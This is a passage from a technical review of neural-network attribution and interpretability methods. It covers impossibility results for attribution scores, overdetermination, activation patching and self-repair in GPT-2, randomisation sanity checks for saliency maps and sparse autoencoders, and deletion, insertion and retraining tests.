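| 0 | 10 | 6 | 7 | none | all three |
| −5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | none | none |
| −6.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | only the 4 | none |
| −8 | 2 | −2 | −1 | all three | none |

In an additive model like this, a feature is necessary exactly when its score is at least as large as the final margin. This is easy to check if the plot shows the final margin, but many plots show only the bars. The rule fails when features interact. In the loan application, a short credit history scored 2 and the applicant was 3.5 above the cutoff, yet correcting the credit history alone reversed the decision.

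### What the impossibility theorem says

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about a slightly different question, which is how the output responds when a feature moves up or down from its current value by at most a distance δ. They treat this as a hypothesis test. A user has two candidate answers, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls". The user sees the attribution scores for one input, but nothing else about the model, and must decide whether to reject the first answer in favour of the second.

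They judge the test by its specificity, the probability of keeping the first answer when it is true, and its sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the relevant answer. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1, so guessing always produces a total of 1. The theorem is that no test can do better:

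specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

It requires three assumptions:

1. The attribution method is complete, and it is linear in the following sense: if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values more than δ away.
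3. The class of possible models is rich enough. For either candidate answer, it must include models that behave that way within δ of the current value and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Two models with a single feature show why the theorem holds. The feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. The first model is f(x) = x. The second is 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x after that. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The general proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

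Specificity and sensitivity are defined here as worst cases, so a single pair of models can make a test fail. The theorem therefore does not show that scores are random or that they mislead for every network. For this reason, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case. For models of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, they proved that under certain baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

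The theorem also does not cover removing a feature by setting it to a single baseline value. In the one-feature example, doing so changes both outputs from 1 to 0, which matches the score of 1. Scores can fail to show the effect of removal only when there are at least two features, as in min(1, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1).

The experiments tested whether trained networks behave as badly as the theorem allows. They used five tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. The two tasks were to work out whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but they were also close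 to guessing on the images.

The result has three practical limits. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to that feature, although methods that are complete and linear can fail even for such changes. Finally, the theorem applies only when people rely on the scores alone, and anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in any of ten features, alone or together, moves the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the features do. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one feature.

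### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers knew about the problem with min(1, a + b) long before neural networks were common. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies one of their standard examples to interpretability research. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The philosopher David Lewis held that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. By that definition, the shattering depends on neither throw, although it seems absurd to say that neither rock broke the bottle. Philosophers call this kind of case **overdetermination**.

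In an example of **pre-emption**, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. We can write this as a + (1 − a)b, where a is 1 if Suzy throws and b is 1 if Billy does. When both throw, Suzy's term, a, is 1 and Billy's term, (1 − a)b, is 0. When only Billy throws, his term is 1.

Expanding the formula gives a + b − ab, in which a and b are interchangeable. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs and treats interchangeable features alike must therefore give Suzy and Billy the same score. Integrated gradients and Shapley values each give them ½. Finding out whose rock broke the bottle would require looking inside the model at the term (1 − a)b.

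A factor can also be neither necessary nor sufficient and still matter. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes the status of such factors as a key challenge in explaining complex events. For example, any two of the three features with a baseline margin of −5 produce the decision, so none of the three is necessary, and none is sufficient alone.

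One objection is that these puzzles depend on events that either happen or don't, whereas activations and outputs vary continuously. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a threshold to continuous effects and list the components above it, so the same puzzles arise. If two neurons both push a third towards its maximum, removing only one of them has a small effect, and both may be left off the list.

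Mueller also cautions against exaggerating the problem. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though pre-emption was better documented. Several causes of the same output usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect.

### Testing for necessity and sufficiency separately

The two forms of activation patching test for necessity and sufficiency. *Noising* replaces one component's activation in a normal run with its value from an altered prompt. If the answer changes, the component was necessary in that setting. *Denoising* runs the model on the altered prompt and restores one component's normal activation. If the original answer returns, that component was sufficient.

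Noising one feature of min(1, a + b) has no effect, and denoising one restores the whole output. For max(0, a + b − 1), noising one feature removes the whole output, and denoising one has no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort the connections between components into three kinds: OR gates, which denoising finds; AND gates, which noising finds; and additive connections, which both find. In GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the OR gates almost always combined connections with the same function, while the AND gates usually combined connections with different functions.

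Removing a single connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output, as expected. This is weak confirmation, however, since they had classified a connection as part of an OR gate partly because noising did not detect it. They also found that additive connections contributed considerably more to the output than AND or OR gates, which fits Mueller's view that the effects of causes usually add up.

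The choice between noising and denoising can change which components look important. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both methods, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the two prompts differ by one word, but only 0.15 for the names task in GPT-2 Medium. A report that a component matters is therefore incomplete unless it states which form of patching the researchers used.

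### Backup components and self-repair

In the names task about Mary and John, three of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating them reduced the margin between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29.

The margin holds up because other heads change their outputs to compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads, and their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. When Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

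Besides the backups, heads that lower the logits of words the model is about to copy also contribute to self-repair in GPT-2 Small. Removing the name movers leaves less copying to suppress, so these heads lower the correct name's logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the names task to two of these heads.

Self-repair is common in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might have trained a model to work without some of its parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a special task. Self-repair only partly made up for the loss of many heads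 in later layers, so ablating them still changed the logits by a small but noticeable amount.

These results limit what both attribution and ablation can show. A name mover can have a tall bar without being necessary, because its backups would take over if it were removed. A backup can have a very short bar even though the decision would depend on it if the name movers failed. Even if ablating a component changes nothing, the model may have been using it.

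Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can reliably distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing, because in some models all three are identical for both. Their method ranks heads by how much each head's ablation effect grows when the name movers are removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best method that used only the intact model, a version of Kramár and colleagues' attribution patching, did so 67% of the time.

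The result depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads, with similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. Someone therefore has to identify the main components before using the method. The method also did much worse outside this well-studied case. Across twelve tests on four kinds of component, the average rank correlation between its scores and the measured repair was only 0.12.

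### Groups of features

Ablating features one at a time can miss redundant features, so one remedy is to ablate them together. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, did this with small transformers trained to sort numbers. Some attention heads had large gradients, but ablating them one at a time reduced accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points.

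Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss from one head. A typical model had three or four such heads, so adding their individual effects gives an expected loss of about 11 points. The joint loss is roughly four times that, which is still good evidence of redundancy. The scores were the sizes of the gradients with respect to the heads' weights, while attribution scores concern activations, so the result applies to attribution scores only indirectly.

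Effects can also combine in the opposite way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small reduced the margin in the names task by less than patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit did. Some of the other heads must have been lowering the margin, at least once the circuit was disrupted.

Testing every group is impossible for a large autoencoder. With 32,768 latents there are about 537 million pairs, and redundancy may involve more than two latents. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) test random combinations instead. They split a model's weights into small parts. A part counts as unimportant for an input only if removing it, wholly or partly, along with any selection of the other unimportant parts, leaves the output unchanged. A similar rule for features could not classify both features of min(1, a + b)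 as unimportant, because removing both takes the output to 0. But the rule would not determine which one to keep, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have shown that their method finds the right parts in small models whose mechanisms they already knew.

### Two studies that count decisions

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on GPT-2 Small's activations for the names task. Some latents were highly active when a particular name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. Ablating one of these latents lowered the margin by about 0.7 logits on prompts where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating fifteen of them together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts.

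Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary, and that the model has redundant ways of doing the task. The evidence supports the first conclusion much better than the second. Each latent mainly affects its own name, so ablating fifteen of them removes only about one relevant latent from a typical prompt. Taking 0.7 away from a margin of 3.7 would not change the decision even in a purely additive model with no redundancy. To show self-repair, Munigety would have needed to find other components contributing more after the ablation, as Gong and colleagues did.

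Munigety chose the latents by how selective they were for a name, not by attribution score, but selectivity was a poor guide to their effects. Among the ten most selective latents, those with more extreme ratios of activity between right and wrong names tended to have smaller effects when ablated (a correlation of −0.56, from only ten points). Changing the sentence structure left the latents nearly as active as before but reduced the average effect of ablating one from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

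In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) report flipped decisions separately from changes in probability. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's latents as input, to predict whether an AI agent's next step requires a tool, such as a search for financial data. They then set the probe's highest-ranked latents to zero and ran the probe again on ten steps for each model.

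| Model | Latents set to zero | Decisions flipped | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.15 |

Removing ten latents from the GPT-OSS probe changed the probability by 0.43 on average, but six of the ten decisions stayed the same. Someone who saw only the average change could easily think that these latents decided most of the cases. Removing twenty latents instead of ten made the average change slightly smaller, presumably because some of the extra latents had been moving the probability in the opposite direction.

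Tatsat and Shater measured the probe's decisions, not the agent's. They did not rerun either model with the latents removed, so their results do not show whether the model would still have called a tool. The results suggest that the signal is more concentrated in GPT-OSS than in Gemma, but differences between the probes may explain much of this. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 latents and a training method that favours relying on few of them, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 and a method that tends to spread weight across correlated latents.

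## Randomisation tests of whether a plot depends on the trained model

A tall bar at an unnecessary feature can still reflect something the model has learned. Some attribution methods have a more basic problem. They produce nearly the same plot for a trained model as for a copy with random weights.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found this problem in attribution plots for images. In these plots, called saliency maps, each pixel is a feature, and its brightness or colour shows its score. The team compared several types of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps and highlighted areas that seemed relevant to the model's prediction. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to find out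 whether it depends on the model, so the team proposed two tests.

### Randomising the weights

The model parameter randomisation test compares the scores for one input before and after random numbers replace the model's learned weights:

1. Compute the scores with the trained model.
2. Randomise the top layer, which is the one nearest the output, and compute the scores again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer is random.
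4. At each stage, measure how similar the scores are to the original ones.

If a method's scores depend on the weights, the similarity should fall. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet photographs, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (images of clothing). They got similar results when they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

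They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and all four averaged within 0.005 of zero.

### Shuffling the labels

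In the data randomisation test, the researcher shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network of the same design on them. The scores from this network should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Large networks can memorise shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on such labels until they got more than 95% of the training examples right, but their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The networks had learned nothing about how digits relate to their names. If retraining a model on randomly assigned diagnoses did not change its map of a CT scan, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

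### Which methods passed

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. Grad-CAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the channels up to produce a coarse map of the regions that support an answer.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | scores changed | scores changed |
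| Grad-CAM | scores changed | map changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | map looked similar, but signed rank correlation fell to zero | signs changed, but the digit was still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but the map still highlighted the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. They also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those from a network with completely random weights.

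Grad-CAM passes less clearly than the table suggests. Its maps for Inception v3 after randomisation were among the most similar to the originals by SSIM, with scores close to those of guided backpropagation.

Maps from a random network can look sensible because the network's design already makes it respond to edges. The paper shows this for a network that slides one small filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The pattern of active ReLUs changes at an edge, so edges can show up in the map even if the filter is random.

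### Integrated gradients and the signs of the scores

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several stages of randomisation.

Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped to introduce integrated gradients, replied to an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In *A Note about* (2018), they argued that the high correlation came from how the researchers had compared the maps.

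Part of the similarity came from black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline all of these pixels score zero. In absolute values, they tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which produces a high correlation even if the other scores are unrelated. If a share p of the features have nonzero scores, and those scores are unrelated, the correlation is about

1 / (1 + p² / (3(1 − p)))

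This is 0.86 when half the scores are nonzero and 0.98 when a fifth are.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, but levelled off at about 0.4. Integrated gradients multiplies an average slope by a pixel's distance from the baseline, and randomising the model changes only the slope. Bright pixels therefore tend to have large scores in the maps from both the trained and randomised models. Multiplying the images by two independent sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424, almost the same as the observed level. Keeping the signs brought the correlation down to zero.

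The sum of the scores also approached zero as the network became random, but the plots did not show this. Rescaling every map to the full range of brightness made small scores look as strong as large ones.

In the full version of their paper, Adebayo and colleagues report correlations with and without signs, and accept that the signs change. They reply that people look at the picture, and that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine one. Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need better ways of drawing the scores, and do not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy. The scores themselves seem to have passed the test, although the usual way of drawing them did not.

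In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input adds the input's structure to the map. When they ran the tests on text, the conclusions from images did not directly carry over.

### Running the test on a plot over feature indices

To test a plot with feature indices on the horizontal axis, keep the input, baseline, output and order of the features the same, randomise the weights, and compute the scores again. Then rank the features in each plot and calculate

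ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and n is the number of features. This formula assumes that there are no ties. Here is an invented example that uses gradient times input:

| Feature | Value | Trained slope | Trained score | Random slope | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | −0.3 | −12 |
| 2 | 20 | −0.4 | −8 | −0.5 | −10 |
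| 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | −0.3 | −3 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.8 | −4 | −0.7 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 36 with signs, which gives a ρ of −0.03, and to 2 with absolute values, which gives a ρ of 0.94. In a plot of absolute values, feature 1 has the tallest bar in both models simply because its value is 40.

One random model is not enough for such a short list. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of n features has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six features, so the researcher should average over many random models. For 32,768 independent features the standard deviation is about 0.006, so a correlation of 0.03 would be detectable but still very small.

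A correlation across the whole plot can also miss changes in the peaks, because most of the 32,768 scores may be close to zero. Counting how many of the top ten features remain in the top ten helps detect these changes. Two unrelated top-ten lists would share 0.003 features on average.

An autoencoder learns its latents from the trained model's activations, so the latents no longer fit if the layers below them are randomised. A researcher can instead randomise only the layers above them, which changes the slopes but not the latents' activations. This creates the same problem as the bright pixels. If only 50 of 32,768 latents are active and the baseline is zero, the formula for shared zeros gives a correlation of almost exactly 1 for absolute scores, even when the slopes are unrelated. The comparison should therefore keep the signs and leave out the inactive latents.

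A credit model made of decision trees has no layers of weights to randomise, so the natural test is to shuffle the labels and retrain the model.

### The choice of task

MNIST may be a poor choice for these tests. Each image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map might too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps may then result from the task rather than a fault in the method. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where a photograph often shows one object in the centre.

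They designed tasks for which they knew the correct map and expected a random network's map to differ from it. For example, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. They also joined pairs of ImageNet photographs, one from each of two groups of classes, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. For a pair that included an espresso, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both photographs. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test on these tasks.

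This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. But on ordinary photographs, somebody using it to look for a fault in Inception v3 could still have got much the same map from a random network. Yona and Greenfeld also compared the maps by eye, without a similarity measure. However, they show that the choice of task can decide whether a method passes the test, and they worry that the test may be too easy to help choose between methods.

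### Noise and surviving structure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that methods that do badly on the randomisation test can do well on a test in which they blurred the highest-scoring parts of an image and measured how far the prediction fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

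They offer two explanations. One is that the randomisation test rewards noise. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Binder and colleagues prove that if the average scores are fixed and the expected covariance is not negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Independent random noise has zero covariance. A method that ignored the model and drew new random scores each time would therefore get an excellent result. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since it also averages zero for independent noise.

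Running a method twice on the same trained model would show whether it draws random scores. Gradients would pass this check because they are the same each time, but in deep ReLU networks they vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does. This noise-like variation may be one reason gradients did so well.

The other explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot either, so its score should be near zero before and after randomisation. Areas with large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are ten times as strong. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

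Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. Binder and colleagues found that in ResNet-34, which has these connections, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. An accurate explanation should not change much if the model's output hasn't.

Structure that survives randomisation cannot explain all of the original results, because guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a method's scores, not to rank the methods that pass.

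### Repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions of the weight test. One, the smooth version, makes 50 noisy copies of the input and averages their maps before comparing the trained and random models. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, so that trained lower layers do not pass information to randomised layers above them.

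Averaging removes some of the noise that had kept similarity low. As expected, the gradient methods did worse on the smooth version, while guided backpropagation's result barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The noise that this kind of averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

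The efficient version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and calculates their entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. A map with a few peaks and many scores near zero has low entropy. The result is the relative increase in entropy when the whole model becomes random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

For example, if 90% of the trained model's scores are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random model's scores are split evenly between two bins, the entropy is 0.69 and the result is about 1.1. Hedström and colleagues expect a good method to give a positive result, because a random model should give a less informative explanation.

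Comparing entropy could be useful for latents, because entropy does not depend on which index has which score. A researcher could train a new autoencoder on the random model and compare the two plots' entropy, even though latent 14,203 would represent something different in each. But if randomisation moves a peak to another feature without changing its height, the difference in entropy is zero.

The efficient version changed the ranking of methods a great deal. It put guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing their order in the original test. Hedström and colleagues also included random scores, which should come last. These did worse than in the original test, but in some settings they still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

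Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the tests themselves were, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives similar results after small changes to the inputs or weights and different results after disruptive ones. In all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, at least one of the new versions was more reliable than the original. The improvement ranged from 0.001 to 0.14, and no version scored above 0.74.

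The output of all ten real methods changed to some degree when the model was randomised, so Hedström and colleagues say that they all pass a simple yes-or-no test. This includes guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had said failed. Without a threshold for how much change is enough, similar results can be judged a pass or a fail.

### Random networks as a comparison

By 2026, Sarpong and Commey had included a randomisation test in their reporting checklist for attribution plots. Researchers have also extended the idea to other methods of analysing networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, collects evidence that random networks can be given plausible explanations by many methods, including saliency maps, classifiers trained on activations, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits.

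A result like this is not always a mistake, because a random network still passes on information about its input. One of the paper's experiments tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the places' names. The embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation. After they passed through layers with random weights, the figure was still about 38%. Comparing the model with random guessing would therefore credit the later layers with information that was already in the embeddings. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the randomised ones, which suggests that those layers added something.

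*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests testing an attribution method by calculating the correlation between its scores and the effects of real interventions, then comparing the trained model's correlation with those of random models. This could be misleading, because a perfectly accurate method would have a correlation of 1 on every model, so the trained model would not stand out and the p-value would be 1. Describing random networks accurately is a good sign in a method, but a plot that stays the same when the model's behaviour has changed is a bad sign.

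The paper also calls ruling out random networks "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can remain, for example when an output is overdetermined.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also randomise the features and leave the model alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in February 2026 with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

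- In a **frozen decoder**, the directions are random and never change.
- In a **frozen encoder**, the weights that determine when each latent is active are random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In a **soft-frozen decoder**, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

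Their headline comparison shows small differences:

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of recognising a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the fully trained autoencoder on most of these measures, but it is not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A latent that turns 37 degrees towards a concept's direction can raise its similarity to that direction to about 0.6, so the decoder can still learn a lot.

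The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. They explained 58% and 60% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. In one autoencoder design, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 for changing facts and the frozen encoder scored 0.63, while the fully trained version scored 0.72 to 0.74. The results for recognising concepts are more worrying. The frozen decoder matched the fully trained version at 0.70 in one setting, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues think the frozen versions do this well partly because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

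They also trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They say an autoencoder would provide stronger evidence of having learned real features if it substantially outperformed the restricted versions.

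None of their measures used attribution scores, so the results do not show that peaks at latents are false. Moving the activations along a random direction may still have a real effect on the output. The results matter more for a latent's label, because if a partly random latent can get a convincing description, such a description is weaker evidence that the model uses that concept.

### How much a pass or failure proves

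A method can fail the randomisation test because of how the test was set up. Integrated gradients seemed to fail because of black pixels in the images and the use of absolute attribution values, and guided backpropagation passed on a different task. Before rejecting a method, a researcher should check that randomisation changed the model's output and that a correct plot would have changed too.

A method can pass a randomisation test even if every peak is in the wrong place. Suppose we take an accurate method and move each score to the next feature, with the last score moving to feature 1. The rank correlation between the trained and random models' plots stays the same, because the scores move in the same way in both plots. Reversing the sign of every score in both plots does not change the correlation either, so both altered methods would pass whenever the accurate one did. A pass therefore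 shows at most that the scores depend on the weights, not that the feature at a particular peak affects the output.

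## Tests that remove the highest-scoring features

A more direct way to check a plot is to remove the features with the tallest bars and measure how far the output falls. If the features with the highest scores are the ones that matter, removing them should lower the output more than removing the same number of features at random.

To draw a deletion curve, researchers start with the full input, remove features from the highest score down, and plot the model's output after each step. For an insertion curve, they start with every feature removed and restore the features in the same order. They usually summarise each curve by the area under it. A good ranking should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

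### Curves for one loan application

In the loan application from the opening section, the Shapley scores were 3 for missed payments, 2.5 for recent inquiries, and 2 each for a short credit history and high utilisation. These last two factors add 4 only when both are present. Removing a factor means giving it the baseline applicant's value.

The table shows the log-odds above the baseline as the factors go. The random order is inquiries, credit history, utilisation, missed payments.

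| Factors removed | Attribution order | One random order | Average of all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Area** | **3.81** | **4.44** | **3.92** |

The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so each step is ¼ wide. With straight lines between the points, the first area is (9.5/2 + 6.5 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3.81.

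In the deletion test, the attribution order does much better than this random order but barely better than the average order. The best deletion order removes utilisation first, then missed payments and inquiries, and has an area of 3.19. In the insertion test, no order does better than the attribution order. The model's output goes 0, 3, 5.5, 5.5, 9.5, for an area of 4.69, while the average order again has an area of 3.92.

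The scores are exact Shapley values, so the disagreement is not due to an error in them. Removing either feature of the interacting pair loses the pair's whole contribution of 4, so a good deletion order removes one of them early. Restoring only one of them gains nothing, so a good insertion order leaves the pair until last. Deletion is closer to a test of necessity and insertion to a test of sufficiency, and a plot can do well on one and badly on the other.

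Some researchers instead define deletion as removing the least important features first, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. This leaves the same features in place as insertion does, so if both tests replace removed features in the same way, the area under one curve determines the area under the other. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining models that process video, omits least-important-first deletion for this reason.

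### When the damaged input is the problem

Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with another colour, such as grey. The replacement is called the fill here, to distinguish it from the baseline used in an attribution method. A photograph covered in grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may fall for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. This cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, so most of the original fall happened because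 the first network had not been trained on damaged images.

### The first repair: retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution was ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed scores for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the result. If the new network's accuracy fell sharply, the removed pixels had been informative. They did this for 18 scoring methods at several levels of removal on three datasets, training five networks each time.

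Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random scores on all three datasets. They also did no better than an edge detector. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of the image did not help, but squaring the scores before averaging helped a lot.

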